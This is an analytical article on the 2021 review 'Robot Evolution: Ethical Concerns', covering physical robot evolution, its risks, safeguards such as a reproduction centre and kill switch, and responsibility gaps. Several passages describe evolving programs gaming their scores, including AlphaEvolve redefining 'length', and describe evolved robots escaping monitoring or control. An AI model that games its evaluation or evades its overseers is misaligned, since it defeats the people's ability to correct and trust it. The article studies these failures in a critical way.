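# "Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns" (2021) by Eiben, Ellers, Meynen and Nyholm: argument and reception

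## The paper and the technology it is about

*Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns* (2021) is a review article by Ágoston Eiben, Jacintha Ellers, Gerben Meynen and Sven Nyholm. It is about physical robot evolution, a process that selects real robots, not just simulated ones, reproduces them with variation and builds the offspring. The authors argue that this process weakens human control over the robots it produces, and that researchers should work out how to keep it safe before the technology matures. The journal *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* received the manuscript on 20 July 2021, accepted it on 11 October and published it on 3 November.

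Eiben is a professor of artificial intelligence at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and the university's page *Robotic evolution* lists the first "robot baby", described below, among his achievements. He started the study and contributed the robotics. Ellers, an ecologist at the same university, checked the biology and brought in the literature on natural evolution. Meynen, who works in philosophy in Amsterdam and in law at Utrecht University, and Nyholm, a philosopher at Utrecht, connected the study to the ethics of AI. This range of fields is visible in the paper, where the four principles of medical ethics and a plague of locusts appear within a page of each other.

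The article reports no experiments. It opens with a survey of the technology and introduces second-order engineering, which means building an evolutionary system that then produces the robots. A short part on ethical principles identifies harm and responsibility as the pressing concerns. The part on harm distinguishes multiplication risk (robots reproduce without limit and use up space, energy or materials), maladaptation risk (selection for a task favours traits that harm people) and domination risk (robots come to surpass people and arrange human life for them). Next comes meaningful human control, which may be indirect but keeps a system responsive to human reasons and traceable to a responsible person. The authors propose safeguards and describe how evolution might get round them. They then discuss the responsibility gap, where someone should answer for a harm or risk but no one is a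 fitting candidate. In the last part before the conclusion, they ask what people might owe to evolving robots.

### How a robot could have offspring

Programmers have used evolutionary algorithms since the late twentieth century, and the practice is now routine. These algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, score them, and make new candidates by mixing and altering the better ones. Physical robot evolution applies the same method to hardware. In terms borrowed from biology, a robot's digital specification is its genotype, and the physical robot built from it is the phenotype.

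Reproduction begins with a new genotype, which software can produce instantly, either by recombination, which randomly mixes the genotypes of two parents, or by mutation, which randomly changes one. Turning the genotype into a working robot is harder. No 3D printer in 2021 could print a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors, so Eiben and colleagues describe a compromise in which a printer makes the body and industrial robot arms add the other components from a store.

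To see the whole cycle, suppose that engineers want a robot to inspect a nuclear plant and have a small population of robots working in a mock-up of one. The case is invented, but *The ARE Robot Fabricator* (Hale, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) describes most of the machinery. A computer scores each robot on how much of the plant it covers. A long robot with two wheels and a short one with four score well, which gives them better odds of becoming parents. The software mixes their genotypes. The child gets the long body and the four wheels, and a mutation moves one wheel towards the back. So far the child is only a list of coordinates for its parts and a file describing the shape of its skeleton.

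Before a robot is built, its genotype has to pass a viability test. A genotype that fails scores zero, and its robot is not built. The test checks whether any parts overlap, whether any piece of the skeleton is too big for the printer or overhangs at an angle it cannot print, whether the robot arm can reach every attachment point, and whether the store holds enough parts. In simulation these faults carry no penalty, and robots that benefit from them readily evolve. Hale and colleagues show simulated robots with overlapping parts and others far too large to print.

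This one passes, so a printer spends several hours making the skeleton. A robot arm then fetches ready-made components, which the engineers call "organs", from an "organ bank": a brain organ containing the electronics and battery, a sensor, and four motorised wheels. The arm fixes each in place and plugs in the cables. Finally, the inherited controller, the software that drives the body, is loaded onto the processor, and the robot starts up.

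The new robot will probably drive badly, because its controller is a blend of its parents' controllers and neither parent had a wheel where this robot has one. Eiben (2021), in *Real-World Robot Evolution*, therefore insists on a period of infancy, in which the robot tries out one controller after another in its own body. Testing new controllers is much faster than building new bodies. Eiben assumes twelve hours to build a robot, ten seconds to load a controller and one minute to test the result. At those rates, a thousand new bodies from a single facility take about 501 days, while a thousand new controllers in one body take less than a day. The robot is tested at the end of infancy. If it fails, the engineers take it apart and return its organs to the bank. If it passes, it joins the adults in the mock-up, where a good score may make it a parent.

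### What existed in 2021

Nobody had run this cycle in full when the review appeared. The review illustrates the field's history with six landmarks, each of which lacked something that evolution or an independent robot needs.

The oldest is GOLEM, which Lipson and Pollack described in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000). They began with 200 empty designs in a simulator and bred them for 300 to 600 generations, favouring those that moved farthest. The program added and removed bars, motors and artificial neurons until some of the designs could crawl. Lipson and Pollack then printed three of the best designs and snapped in the motors by hand. One robot travelled 38.4 centimetres, after correction for its reduced scale, close to the 38.5 predicted by the simulator. Another travelled only 23.4 centimetres instead of 85.1, because its limbs slipped on the real floor.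 This is an example of the "reality gap", a persistent problem with robots evolved in simulation. GOLEM could not learn from the gap, and it neither selected among the printed robots nor bred new ones from them.

In *Self-reproducing machines*, Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and colleagues (2005) described the Molecubes, robots made of identical cubes that could assemble copies of themselves from further cubes. According to The Engineer, a trade magazine, the robots drew their power from contacts in the table and could replicate only if the experimenters supplied more modules. They did not evolve, mainly because they had no genotype and every copy was exact, so there was no variation for selection to act on.

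The Tadros of 2012 were swimming robots that the biologist John Long used to test a hypothesis about early vertebrates. Successive generations were physical robots, but people built them by hand, and each generation took days to weeks.

In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) describe work at Cambridge and ETH Zürich in which a robot arm took over most of that labour. Their "mother robot" glued wooden and motorised cubes together, following a genotype in which each gene held one step of the assembly. It then put the finished robot in an arena, where a camera measured how far it moved in a few seconds. Faster robots were more likely to pass on their genes. Five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots, produced 500 robots in all. Performance rose by more than 40 per cent in every experiment. In one,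 the average speed of the best three robots rose from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres a second.

The Cambridge system combined inheritance, variation and selection in real bodies, which is the strongest evidence from before 2021 that the basic idea is sound. But it lacked a population of independent robots. The robots had no sensors and took their motor commands from a desktop computer. People also dismantled each robot after its test and cleaned off the glue, so only one existed at a time.

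In the Robot Baby Project of 2016, two robots met and reproduced. Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues describe the project in *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (2017). The robots, a "spider" and a "gecko", learned to walk in a pen under an overhead camera, and an average of one and a half motors broke in each learning run. A robot that reached a corner lit by red lamps counted as an adult and began sending mating requests over the wireless network. Once the two had exchanged requests, both sent their genotypes to a server, which recombined them, and the researchers printed and assembled the child by hand. Eiben and colleagues mistakenly list these robots among those without sensors, but each needed a light sensor to detect the red lamps. The project demonstrated reproduction with inheritance but not evolution over generations, because two robots allowed no selection of mates and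 the cycle ran only once.

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project set out to join these pieces. Alan Winfield, one of its leaders, announced it in Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution* (2018) as a four-year effort by teams in York, Bristol, Edinburgh and Amsterdam to breed robots for extreme environments and test them in a mock nuclear plant. A simulated population would evolve alongside the physical one and interbreed with it. By 2019 the Bristol team had demonstrated the Robot Fabricator, the machine that builds the offspring. Its arm attached organs and connected cables, but a person still had to carry the skeleton over from the printer and push on the wheels. Eiben and colleagues credit the project with hands-free construction, but the 2019 demonstration fell somewhat short of that aim. The robots in that demonstration had also evolved in simulation, in a population of 20 over 200 generations.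 Feedback was again missing, because the performance of the physical robots did not yet determine which of them would reproduce.

Eiben wrote in July 2021 that a complete system "has never been realized", and knew of no working facility for training newborn robots. "Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns", published that November, concludes that robot evolution "is not science fiction anymore". The two statements are compatible, but the second is a forecast. Separate groups had demonstrated selection on real bodies, mating between robots and largely automatic assembly, but no one had demonstrated all three together.

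### The earlier warnings

People have been uneasy about where this might lead since the first machines were built. In 2000, Lipson and Pollack remarked that many further steps lay between their printed crawlers and anything dangerous. In *Embodied artificial evolution*, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) treated the danger as an engineering problem, listing "how to stop" directly after "how to start" among the grand challenges of the new field. They imagined evolving explorers on other planets, medical robots in the bloodstream and bacteria bred to clean up oil.

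The three authors feared runaway evolution, meaning uncontrolled growth of the population, perhaps with new and unwanted features. A laboratory can contain such experiments, as it does dangerous viruses, but some of the applications make sense only in the open. For those they wanted a kill switch, though they recognised that the robots might evolve a way round it, since engineers value evolution for finding solutions that no designer thought of. They named this the "Jurassic Park problem", after the story in which dinosaurs bred to be sterile reproduce anyway. A milder "freeze switch", which they also asked for, would stop evolution once the robots were good enough but leave the robots intact. They discussed ethics as such only in the closing paragraph, where they warned that bio-hazard could turn into "robo-hazard".

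Later projects built this warning into their designs. The 2012 paper had described individuals that decide for themselves when and with whom to mate, without a central program in charge. The Robot Baby Project kept that freedom but allowed only one production centre to make the offspring. In 2019, Hale and colleagues explicitly rejected self-replicating robots and any robotic counterpart of eggs or pregnancy, on grounds of ethics and safety. The review's reproduction centre, a single controlled facility where all robots must be made, comes directly from these designs.

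Eiben's article of July 2021 is mostly about whether the technology would work at all. His main concern is that evolution in hardware may be too slow to be useful. He also sorts possible systems by how much people take part in selection and reproduction. At one end, people supervise the process much as they would on a breeding farm, for example in a garden that stands in for a rain forest, and halt it when they have a good robot to copy. At the other end, a colony on a distant planet keeps adapting without direct human oversight. A stop switch is easy to provide on the farm, but it is much harder to see who would use one, and when, on a planet where continued adaptation is the whole purpose.

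The article ends with a short safety argument. Eiben reasons that runaway evolution in a computer can at worst fill the memory or crash the machine, but in the physical world it could do far more damage, so every system for physical evolution needs a way to stop reproduction. The article predicts working fabricators and training facilities, joined to a test ground, within five to ten years.

The ethics review had been with the journal for a week when that article came out on 27 July. The review keeps the switch, but its additions mostly concern the time before the switch is used, including what selection may favour while reproduction is still allowed and who is responsible for the result. It also raises the possibility, not considered in the earlier papers, that shutting the process down might itself wrong the robots.

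## Why evolving robots are said to differ from designed ones

"Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns" depends on a contrast between two kinds of engineering. In first-order engineering, which Eiben and colleagues regard as current practice, people design the robot for its job. In second-order engineering, people build an evolutionary system, and the system builds the robot. In the nuclear-plant example, the engineers supplied the parts, the rules and the score, but none of them designed the long, four-wheeled robot that resulted.

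The term "second-order engineering" is slightly older than the review. Eiben, Hart and colleagues proposed "second-order software engineering" as a new paradigm in *Towards autonomous robot evolution* (2021), a book chapter that went online in December 2020, and added that evolution would produce the hardware as well. Eiben dropped the word "software" in his article of July 2021, and the review repeats his definition almost word for word. The review treats second-order engineering as a reason to worry about evolving robots, whereas the chapter and the July article treat it as a reason to want them, because evolution may find good designs for places that engineers know too little about.

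### The argument, premise by premise

Eiben and colleagues do not set the argument out formally, but it has four steps:

1. People design the evolutionary process and not the robots that come out of it.
2. The process is random, wasteful and inventive.
3. People therefore have less influence over an evolved robot than over a designed one.
4. Evolving robots therefore bring new hazards, on top of those that other robots and AI systems already pose.

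In machine learning, as in robot evolution, people design the process and not the product. Engineers who train a neural network choose its architecture, its training data and a measure of success. An automatic procedure then sets the network's parameters, often billions of them, and nobody knows in advance what they will be. By the review's definition, this is second-order engineering too. The review's description of AI as something humans engineer "directly" was already out of date in 2021. Andreas Matthias had discussed learning machines in 2004, in an article the review cites on responsibility gaps.

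Anything new about evolving robots must lie in their reproduction and changing bodies. On reproduction, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's point that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems. Boudry argues that once a model is in use, its future propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. By contrast, the behaviour of a robot that evolves on the job affects how many offspring it has. Selection can then favour any trait that helps the robot reproduce, including traits its makers never wanted.

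Bodies matter for a more practical reason. An engineer who puts a learning controller on a factory arm still knows the arm's reach and how much it can lift, and can put the safety fence in the right place. If the next generation may have longer arms, the fence has to allow for arms that nobody has built yet. This variation is limited, at least in a system like the one in Bristol, where a robot can have only the organs in the bank. No offspring there will carry a saw, or a stronger motor than those in stock, but evolution can vary the shape of the printed skeleton and the arrangement of the organs on it. The limits would be looser in the planetary colony that Eiben imagines, where the factory might make its raw materials from the local soil and atmosphere.

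The review does not sufficiently qualify its premise that evolution is wasteful. Eiben and colleagues reason that selection produces many failures along with its successes, so automated reproduction may turn out many arbitrary robots, some of which may be harmful. Yet Eiben had argued a few months earlier that physical evolution cannot be this wasteful and that every new robot "must count". With a viability test before construction, most failed designs would never be built. But such a test checks only whether the fabricator can build a robot and whether the robot can function at all, so a harmful design that worked well would pass.

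The evidence that evolution is inventive is much better. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 stories of evolving programs that surprised the people running them. They chose the stories from 90 that researchers had sent in, so the collection shows that such surprises happen, but not how often. The review is especially concerned with large innovations, in which an existing feature acquires a new function. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, say that natural selection typically works in small steps and associate large leaps with human design. The two views are compatible, because a small genetic change can put an old feature to a new use. Feathers, for example, may have kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds to fly.

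How much human influence weakens depends on who does the selecting. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued that natural selection would make advanced AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich replied that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that people with foresight direct it. Dog breeders cannot predict what each puppy will be like, but they greatly influence later generations by deciding which dogs have puppies. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry reports a similar distinction by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They distinguish breeder scenarios, where people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment without such control. The claim that people lose influence is convincing for ecosystem scenarios, such as the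 colony on another planet, but much weaker for a breeding farm, and the review does not separate the two.

Even breeders can lose some control, depending on what they breed for. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, farm animals stayed manageable because breeders selected traits that had no bearing on human control. Selection for intelligence is different, since a cleverer system is better at deception and escape. Something similar could happen with robots that are not clever, because robots bred to climb over rubble will also get better at climbing over fences.

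A similar step from weaker influence to new hazards appears in work on robot swarms. Alan Winfield, a co-author of the 2020 chapter, later examined with other colleagues why existing ethical frameworks for robots and AI are inadequate for swarms. In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) point mainly to emergence. Engineers ordinarily treat an emergent property as a bug and try to remove it, but a swarm is designed to produce useful collective behaviour from many simple robots following local rules. Harmless robots can therefore make up a harmful swarm. In one of their invented cases, small courier robots gather in front of a hospital entrance and block it, a hazard that an assessment of a single courier might well miss.

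Winfield and colleagues conclude that existing methods still apply, but that engineers should add a layer that deals with the swarm as a whole. Of the ten safety questions they adopt, seven concern the swarm and three the individual robot, and all ten fall under familiar principles such as safety and accountability. They also suggest evolving the robots' behaviour with a genetic algorithm that produces controllers people can read, so evolved behaviour can still be understandable.

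The best defence of the review's claim of novelty is probably that evolving robots require someone to assess the population and its possible descendants as well as the robots that exist now, even though they don't call for new values. That is harder than assessing a swarm. Winfield and colleagues expect engineers to test a swarm before deployment and again if they change the design, but in an evolving population every birth changes the design.

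### Multiplication

The review ties each of its three risks to a part of the evolutionary process. Multiplication risk comes from reproduction and exists even if each robot is harmless by itself. Eiben and colleagues compare unlimited reproduction to a plague of locusts, which can devour a whole region's crops and leave people to starve.

How fast a robot population grows depends heavily on how the robots reproduce, as an invented example shows. Suppose that ten robots each make one new robot a month, that their offspring do the same, and that none breaks down. After *n* months there are 10 × 2ⁿ robots, or 40,960 after a year. If instead only a reproduction centre can make robots, and it makes ten a day, it will have made 3,650 after a year. The doubling population overtakes the centre's total in the eighth month, and after two years the figures are about 168 million and 7,300.

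Van Hateren had already described this danger in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (2015), a paper on how symbols could acquire meaning for a machine. He concluded that fully autonomous reproduction would occasionally lead to exponential growth, or "a plague". He also listed what self-reproducing robots would need, including the ability to gather their own materials and energy.

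That is a large requirement. In the example, the last doubling adds 20,480 robots in a month. At Eiben's assumed rate of twelve hours per robot, this would take about 340 fabricators running nonstop. The robots would therefore have to build more printers and assembly arms as well as more robots, and find motors and processors for every new body. Runaway growth is unlikely in any system that depends on an organ bank, but it would become a serious possibility if robots could make everything they need from their surroundings.

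### Maladaptation

Maladaptation risk arises because selection spreads traits that help robots with their task, regardless of the traits' other effects. Robots might dismantle houses to use the stones, cut up car tyres for the rubber or, in the worst case, injure people who got in their way. The name is a little misleading, because biologists call a trait maladaptive when it lowers an organism's own chances of surviving and reproducing, whereas these robots would be very well adapted to their task and the harm would fall on people.

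Simulations have produced many harmless versions of this problem. Lehman and colleagues describe how the computer graphics pioneer Karl Sims tried in 1994 to evolve virtual creatures that could move across land. He scored each creature on its average speed over ten simulated seconds. He had hoped for limbs or a snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to get further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

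Peter Krcah, who built on this work, found that fixing a flawed score can create a new loophole. He wanted creatures that jumped, so he scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some of the best creatures were now long thin poles with a heavy head. They fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air, and scored almost ten times better without jumping.

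Neither case depended on a fault in the simulated physics. A tall machine would also fall over in the real world, so a physical experiment that used the same score could go wrong in the same way.

The problem persists in much more advanced systems. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, evolves computer programs and uses language models to write the mutations. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one user reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it, which improved the score without solving the problem. The researchers had another AI agent look for loopholes before evolution started. This caught many of the usual ones, but new ones still appeared during the runs. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the evolving programs had to choose what a language model should keep in a limited memory. The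 scoring software did not check that a program's choices fitted the limit, and one program exploited this.

Evolution can make a single fault of this kind much worse. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a program that cheats to inflate its score may be chosen as a parent more often than the others, which spreads the cheat through the population.

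None of these programs hurt anyone. They show that a score can reward the wrong behaviour, but not that a robot would take a house apart. However, Sims and Krcah could watch the result, correct the score and easily start again. With physical robots, people might not discover that a score was badly chosen until the robots had done damage.

Robots might also gradually abandon a task that people chose well for them, a possibility the review does not spell out. Van Hateren argues that if agents reproduce autonomously, any goal people have given them will tend to drift towards reproduction, because selection ultimately favours it, unless someone can shield the goal from change. He expects this drift to be slow in something like an insect and much faster in intelligent agents.

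### Domination

The risk of domination comes from emergent change, so nobody selects for it directly. The robots might be superior intellectually, physically or "emotionally", by which Eiben and colleagues mean that the robots would be stable and consistent. Their intentions might be good, and the review compares them to a parent who sees dangers that a child does not and therefore limits where the child may go and what it may do. People would lose some autonomy even if nobody were physically harmed, and unlike children, they could not expect to grow out of the arrangement.

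Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace this idea to the English author Samuel Butler. In 1863 Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he thought they might be better off under the machines' "beneficent rule". He expected kind treatment because the machines would still need people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. He then raised the possibility that machines would one day develop their own reproductive organs, which would remove that reason for kindness.

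Of the three risks, this one has the least to do with evolution. A designed system could end up running people's lives in the same way if they trusted its judgement above their own. The review also does not explain how robots bred for a task such as inspecting a nuclear plant would become superior to people in general.

### How intelligent a dangerous robot has to be

Eiben and colleagues claim that evolving robots could do significant harm with only the intelligence of an animal, because they have bodies and because many simple robots might work together as ants and wasps do. Many examples from biology support the claim. Locusts can cause famine without planning to, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research cites the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

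Animal-level intelligence is enough for a plague of robots only if the robots can also feed and reproduce roughly as animals do. Locusts find their food in the fields and reproduce without a factory. The robots would also have to cooperate, and when Winfield and colleagues published in January 2025, they knew of no commercial deployment of a robot swarm, although researchers had demonstrated several applications. The claim that animal-level intelligence is enough is easier to accept for maladaptation, since one strong machine bred for a badly chosen score could injure someone. It does not cover the intellectual form of domination, which by definition requires robots cleverer than people.

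The review contrasts evolving robots with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in general. Eiben and colleagues wrote in 2021 that many people thought superintelligence implausible, or at least nothing to worry about in the short run, whereas a harmful population of simple robots was easier to believe in. This comparison of how likely the two dangers seemed to people did not show that evolving robots were in fact the more likely danger.

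The comparison with superintelligence seems odd in 2026. Five years ago superintelligence seemed far-fetched, and evolving robots looked realistic beside it. Now concern about superintelligence leaves little room for evolution. Boudry, writing in Quillette, finds that natural selection gets surprisingly little attention in the debate about catastrophic AI risk. He and Friederich agree with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that the debate is too narrowly focused on human-level AI and superintelligence.

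The point about animal-level intelligence does not depend on the comparison and is as strong as it was in 2021. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry now make a similar point about evolving software, which they think could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. But the review's claim that evolving robots are the more believable danger no longer holds, because general-purpose AI has advanced so far since then. That progress also makes domination easier to imagine, though it is now more likely to come from AI that people train than from robots that breed.

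## Control, responsibility and what people might owe to evolving robots

People can't steer an evolving population the way a driver steers a car, so Eiben and colleagues look for indirect control, in which people set the conditions of evolution and leave the individual robots to act for themselves. They propose three safeguards, which are a reproduction centre, simulations to predict where evolution is heading, and "value loading", or giving the robots goals that keep them from endangering people. They admit that all three have weaknesses. They also worry more generally that a population of robots, unlike a car, which stays as it was built, may adapt to whatever restrains it.

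Robots can adapt in this sense without intending to. If a safeguard removes some robots and misses others, those it misses will leave more offspring, and any inherited trait that helped them avoid it will become more common. A safeguard that never changes will therefore become less effective. Eiben and colleagues compare this to an arms race between species and conclude that people would have to keep adjusting the controls.

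### A single place to reproduce

The operators of a reproduction centre know how many robots they have made. They can limit the number made each day and test every newborn before releasing it. They can also halt evolution with a "kill switch", which Eiben et al. describe as shutting down reproduction but leaving existing robots running. A daily limit on births keeps the population down only because robots wear out, so if they last twice as long, there will eventually be twice as many.

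The centre fails as a safeguard if robots find a way to reproduce elsewhere. Eiben and colleagues call this the "Jurassic Park scenario" and think it very unlikely. One reason to agree is that evolution usually builds a complicated ability in steps that each bring some advantage, and a robot that can make half a copy of itself gains nothing from it. As a further precaution, they suggest making every robot depend on an ingredient whose supply people control. The organ bank in Bristol already has this effect, but such an ingredient would be harder to find for a colony that made all its parts from local soil.

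If the centre works, it removes much of the original danger by reducing multiplication risk to the chance of an escape, which Eiben and his colleagues consider very unlikely. Maladaptation risk remains, because limiting births does not determine which traits help a robot succeed at its task.

The centre is also hard to reconcile with the uses the authors have in mind. They expect robots to develop "on the job" on seafloors, in ultra-deep mines and on other planets, "without the need for direct human oversight". A centre in such places could still have a switch under human control. A radio signal takes up to about 20 minutes to reach Mars, which is short compared with the time needed to build a robot. But people on Earth would find it difficult to judge whether a newborn was safe for a place they knew mainly through the robots' own reports.

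### Seeing trouble in advance

With good enough simulations, people could foresee a harmful trait and intervene before it spread. Eiben and colleagues describe this using the image of a "crystal ball", borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They note that engineers can log a robot's messages, actions, sensor readings and internal processes, which gives them far more data than biologists have about wild animals. They concede that nobody can yet predict how real robots will evolve, and that there may be fundamental limits to predicting a population that interacts in a changing and partly unknown environment. But they reply that weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being right in every detail.

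Robot evolution is harder to predict than the comparison with weather suggests. Forecasters can check each day's forecast against the next day's weather, and the physics of the atmosphere stays the same, but evolving robots may develop bodies unlike any in the data. Even when a design is finished, the reality gap between simulation and the physical world can make a prediction wrong, as it did for GOLEM. It is more realistic to look one generation ahead. The centre could simulate each new genotype before building the robot and destroy any that look dangerous. "Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns" suggests a safety test of this kind.

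Prediction also depends on a steady supply of data. Eiben and colleagues think robots are more likely to escape control by no longer sharing their data than by reproducing in secret. This could begin with a badly placed antenna. If operators recall robots whose data look suspicious, those that transmit poorly will stay in service longer and have more chances to reproduce. Eiben and colleagues propose requiring a data recorder in every robot, like an aircraft's flight recorder, but they expect this to solve only part of the problem. A flight recorder is mainly useful after a crash, and operators need the data while the robot is still running to prevent an accident.

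### Goals that can drift

Value loading could, for example, produce robots that do not want to reproduce independently and so never "revolt" against the centre. But a goal written into the genotype can mutate. Suppose each birth carries a 1 per cent chance of losing the goal. A line of descent then has about a 90 per cent chance of still having it after ten generations, but only a 37 per cent chance after a hundred. If robots without the goal also leave more offspring, it will disappear from the population faster.

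Eiben and colleagues reply that the centre should screen newborns to check that they still have the goal. In the example, a screening test that caught nine out of ten failures would raise the chance that the goal is still present after a hundred generations from 37 to about 90 per cent. They also call for new technology that combines unchangeable values with adaptable bodies and behaviour. Engineers might keep goals out of the genotype and install identical ones in every newborn, but the rest of the robot would still change. A rule against touching people works only if the robot can detect people, and a robot in a later generation might have its only sensor pointing at the floor.

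A screening test can also miss dangers it does not cover. If the test room has no stairs, a robot that behaves dangerously only on stairs will pass, and so will any offspring that inherit the habit. Operators would therefore need to vary the tests and revise them whenever a robot does something unexpected.

### Robots that people like

The remaining way robots could escape human control depends on human feelings, and Eiben et al. offer no remedy for it. They argue that people's responses to robots come from brains adapted to other people and familiar animals. Big eyes, a certain way of moving or "lovely" sounds might lead someone to give a robot extra energy, let it reproduce or refuse to switch it off. Such features could spread even if no robot intended to be appealing.

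A reproduction centre might make this problem worse. If robots can reproduce only with a person's permission, any trait that helps a robot get permission becomes an advantage. Operators could reduce selection for such traits by choosing parents from performance records, without meeting the robots.

There is some evidence that people have moral feelings about robots. Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, explains that people infer a mind from cues such as gaze, rhythm, closeness and touch, which a robot can supply because it has a body. The article cites experiments by Archer, Wilks and Sommer (2025) suggesting that moral judgements about harming robots vary with context. However, people who disapprove of violence against a robot might still be willing to switch it off. The evolutionary worry also depends on the likeable features being heritable and on operators'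 fondness affecting which robots have offspring, generation after generation.

### The responsibility gap

If a robot hurts someone despite these safeguards, somebody should presumably answer for it. According to Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), the operator is normally responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer when it does not. Learning machines upset this arrangement because their behaviour depends partly on what they learn after leaving the factory. A responsibility gap arises when nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

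One of Matthias's examples is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can change how it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power, and while galloping around a flat it runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and the parents did not ask for it, so it is unclear who is fairly to blame.

Matthias had already considered evolution. Designers who use a genetic algorithm leave the solution to evolution but still choose the symbols in the genome and what each one means. In genetic programming, the program itself evolves, so they lose that control too. The programmer gradually changes from a coder into a "creator of software organisms". The Bristol engineers are closer to designers using a genetic algorithm, because they decide which organs exist and how a genotype describes them. They give up further control when a newborn robot learns to use its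 body.

Matthias is mainly concerned with who is to blame after something has gone wrong. Eiben and colleagues also ask who should take precautions beforehand. Maternowska (2023), in *Dylematy etyczne związane z ewolucją robotów*, a Polish article that builds on the review, adopts a finer classification by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. It distinguishes four problems:

- Nobody is culpable for a harm.
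- A professional cannot explain a system's decision to the person it affects.
- Officials cannot explain such decisions to the public.
- The people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable to fulfil it.

As Maternowska notes, the problem of culpability is older than learning machines. Bureaucracies and corporations can also cause harm that many people contributed to and no one person is clearly to blame for.

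### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes it as still relatively vague and contested in law. Eiben and colleagues rely on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). On this account, a person who merely pushes a button whenever a light comes on is not in control. Someone who held the kill switch but could not tell when to use it would also lack control.

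Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions. One, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour should change accordingly. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

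Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

Eiben and colleagues think their safeguards largely satisfy the tracking condition. The centre would let people monitor the number and types of robots, simulations would show where evolution was heading, and the operators could use the kill switch if the robots stopped serving human interests. Eiben and colleagues think tracing needs more work, because nobody yet understands or controls the evolutionary process well enough. They hope research on evolving robots will provide some of that understanding. They are unsure how far designers can be responsible for effects that emerge over several generations, though they say engineers can log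 every genotype and family tree.

Their verdict on tracking is too favourable. It rests partly on the simulations, which they admit are beyond reach. They rely mostly on monitoring, but monitoring a system does not make it respond to moral reasons. The centre as a whole, including its staff, could respond if the operators noticed a harmful trait and changed the selection score. That response would take at least a generation, and the robots already at work would carry on as before.

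### A harmful robot of the tenth generation

The imaginary inspection robots in their mock-up of a nuclear plant can illustrate the two conditions. The engineers still score them on how much ground they cover. In the fourth generation, a mutation gives one robot a wedge-shaped front that pushes obstacles aside, so it covers more ground. By the tenth generation, every robot has a wedge. One passes a safety test in which all the obstacles are cardboard boxes, then enters the real plant and pushes over a ladder with a technician on it.

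The system has failed the tracking condition. The engineers wanted robots that covered the plant without hurting anyone, but selection responded only to coverage, much as the wolf detector responded to snow. The safety test did not correct this, because pushing a box aside looked harmless.

Tracing is more complicated, because the log shows exactly when the wedge appeared and which robots passed it on, but does not identify a responsible person. Suppose the engineers knew that the test used only boxes, but assumed that the plant manager would decide where the robots could safely go. The manager expected to answer for any accident, but believed that the test covered ladders. Neither had both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same kind of gap between a weapon's programmers, who know its limits, and the commanders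 who use it.

The plant could have closed this gap by appointing one person to approve each generation, training them to understand the robots and giving them the power to stop a release. If that person had seen the wedge and ignored it, responsibility would trace back to the decision to approve the robots, just as a drunk driver's traces back to the decision to drink. Under supervision, ten generations need not make responsibility harder to assign, because each one gives someone another chance to intervene. An unsupervised colony has no such chances, and the authors' doubts about the original designers are much more serious there.

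Some people deny that there is a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument to this effect about autonomous weapons. Commanders who follow proper targeting procedures will use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and those who use it elsewhere are to blame for that decision, so a person is responsible either way. A broader version would be that anyone who knowingly starts an unpredictable process must answer for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves say that people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin.

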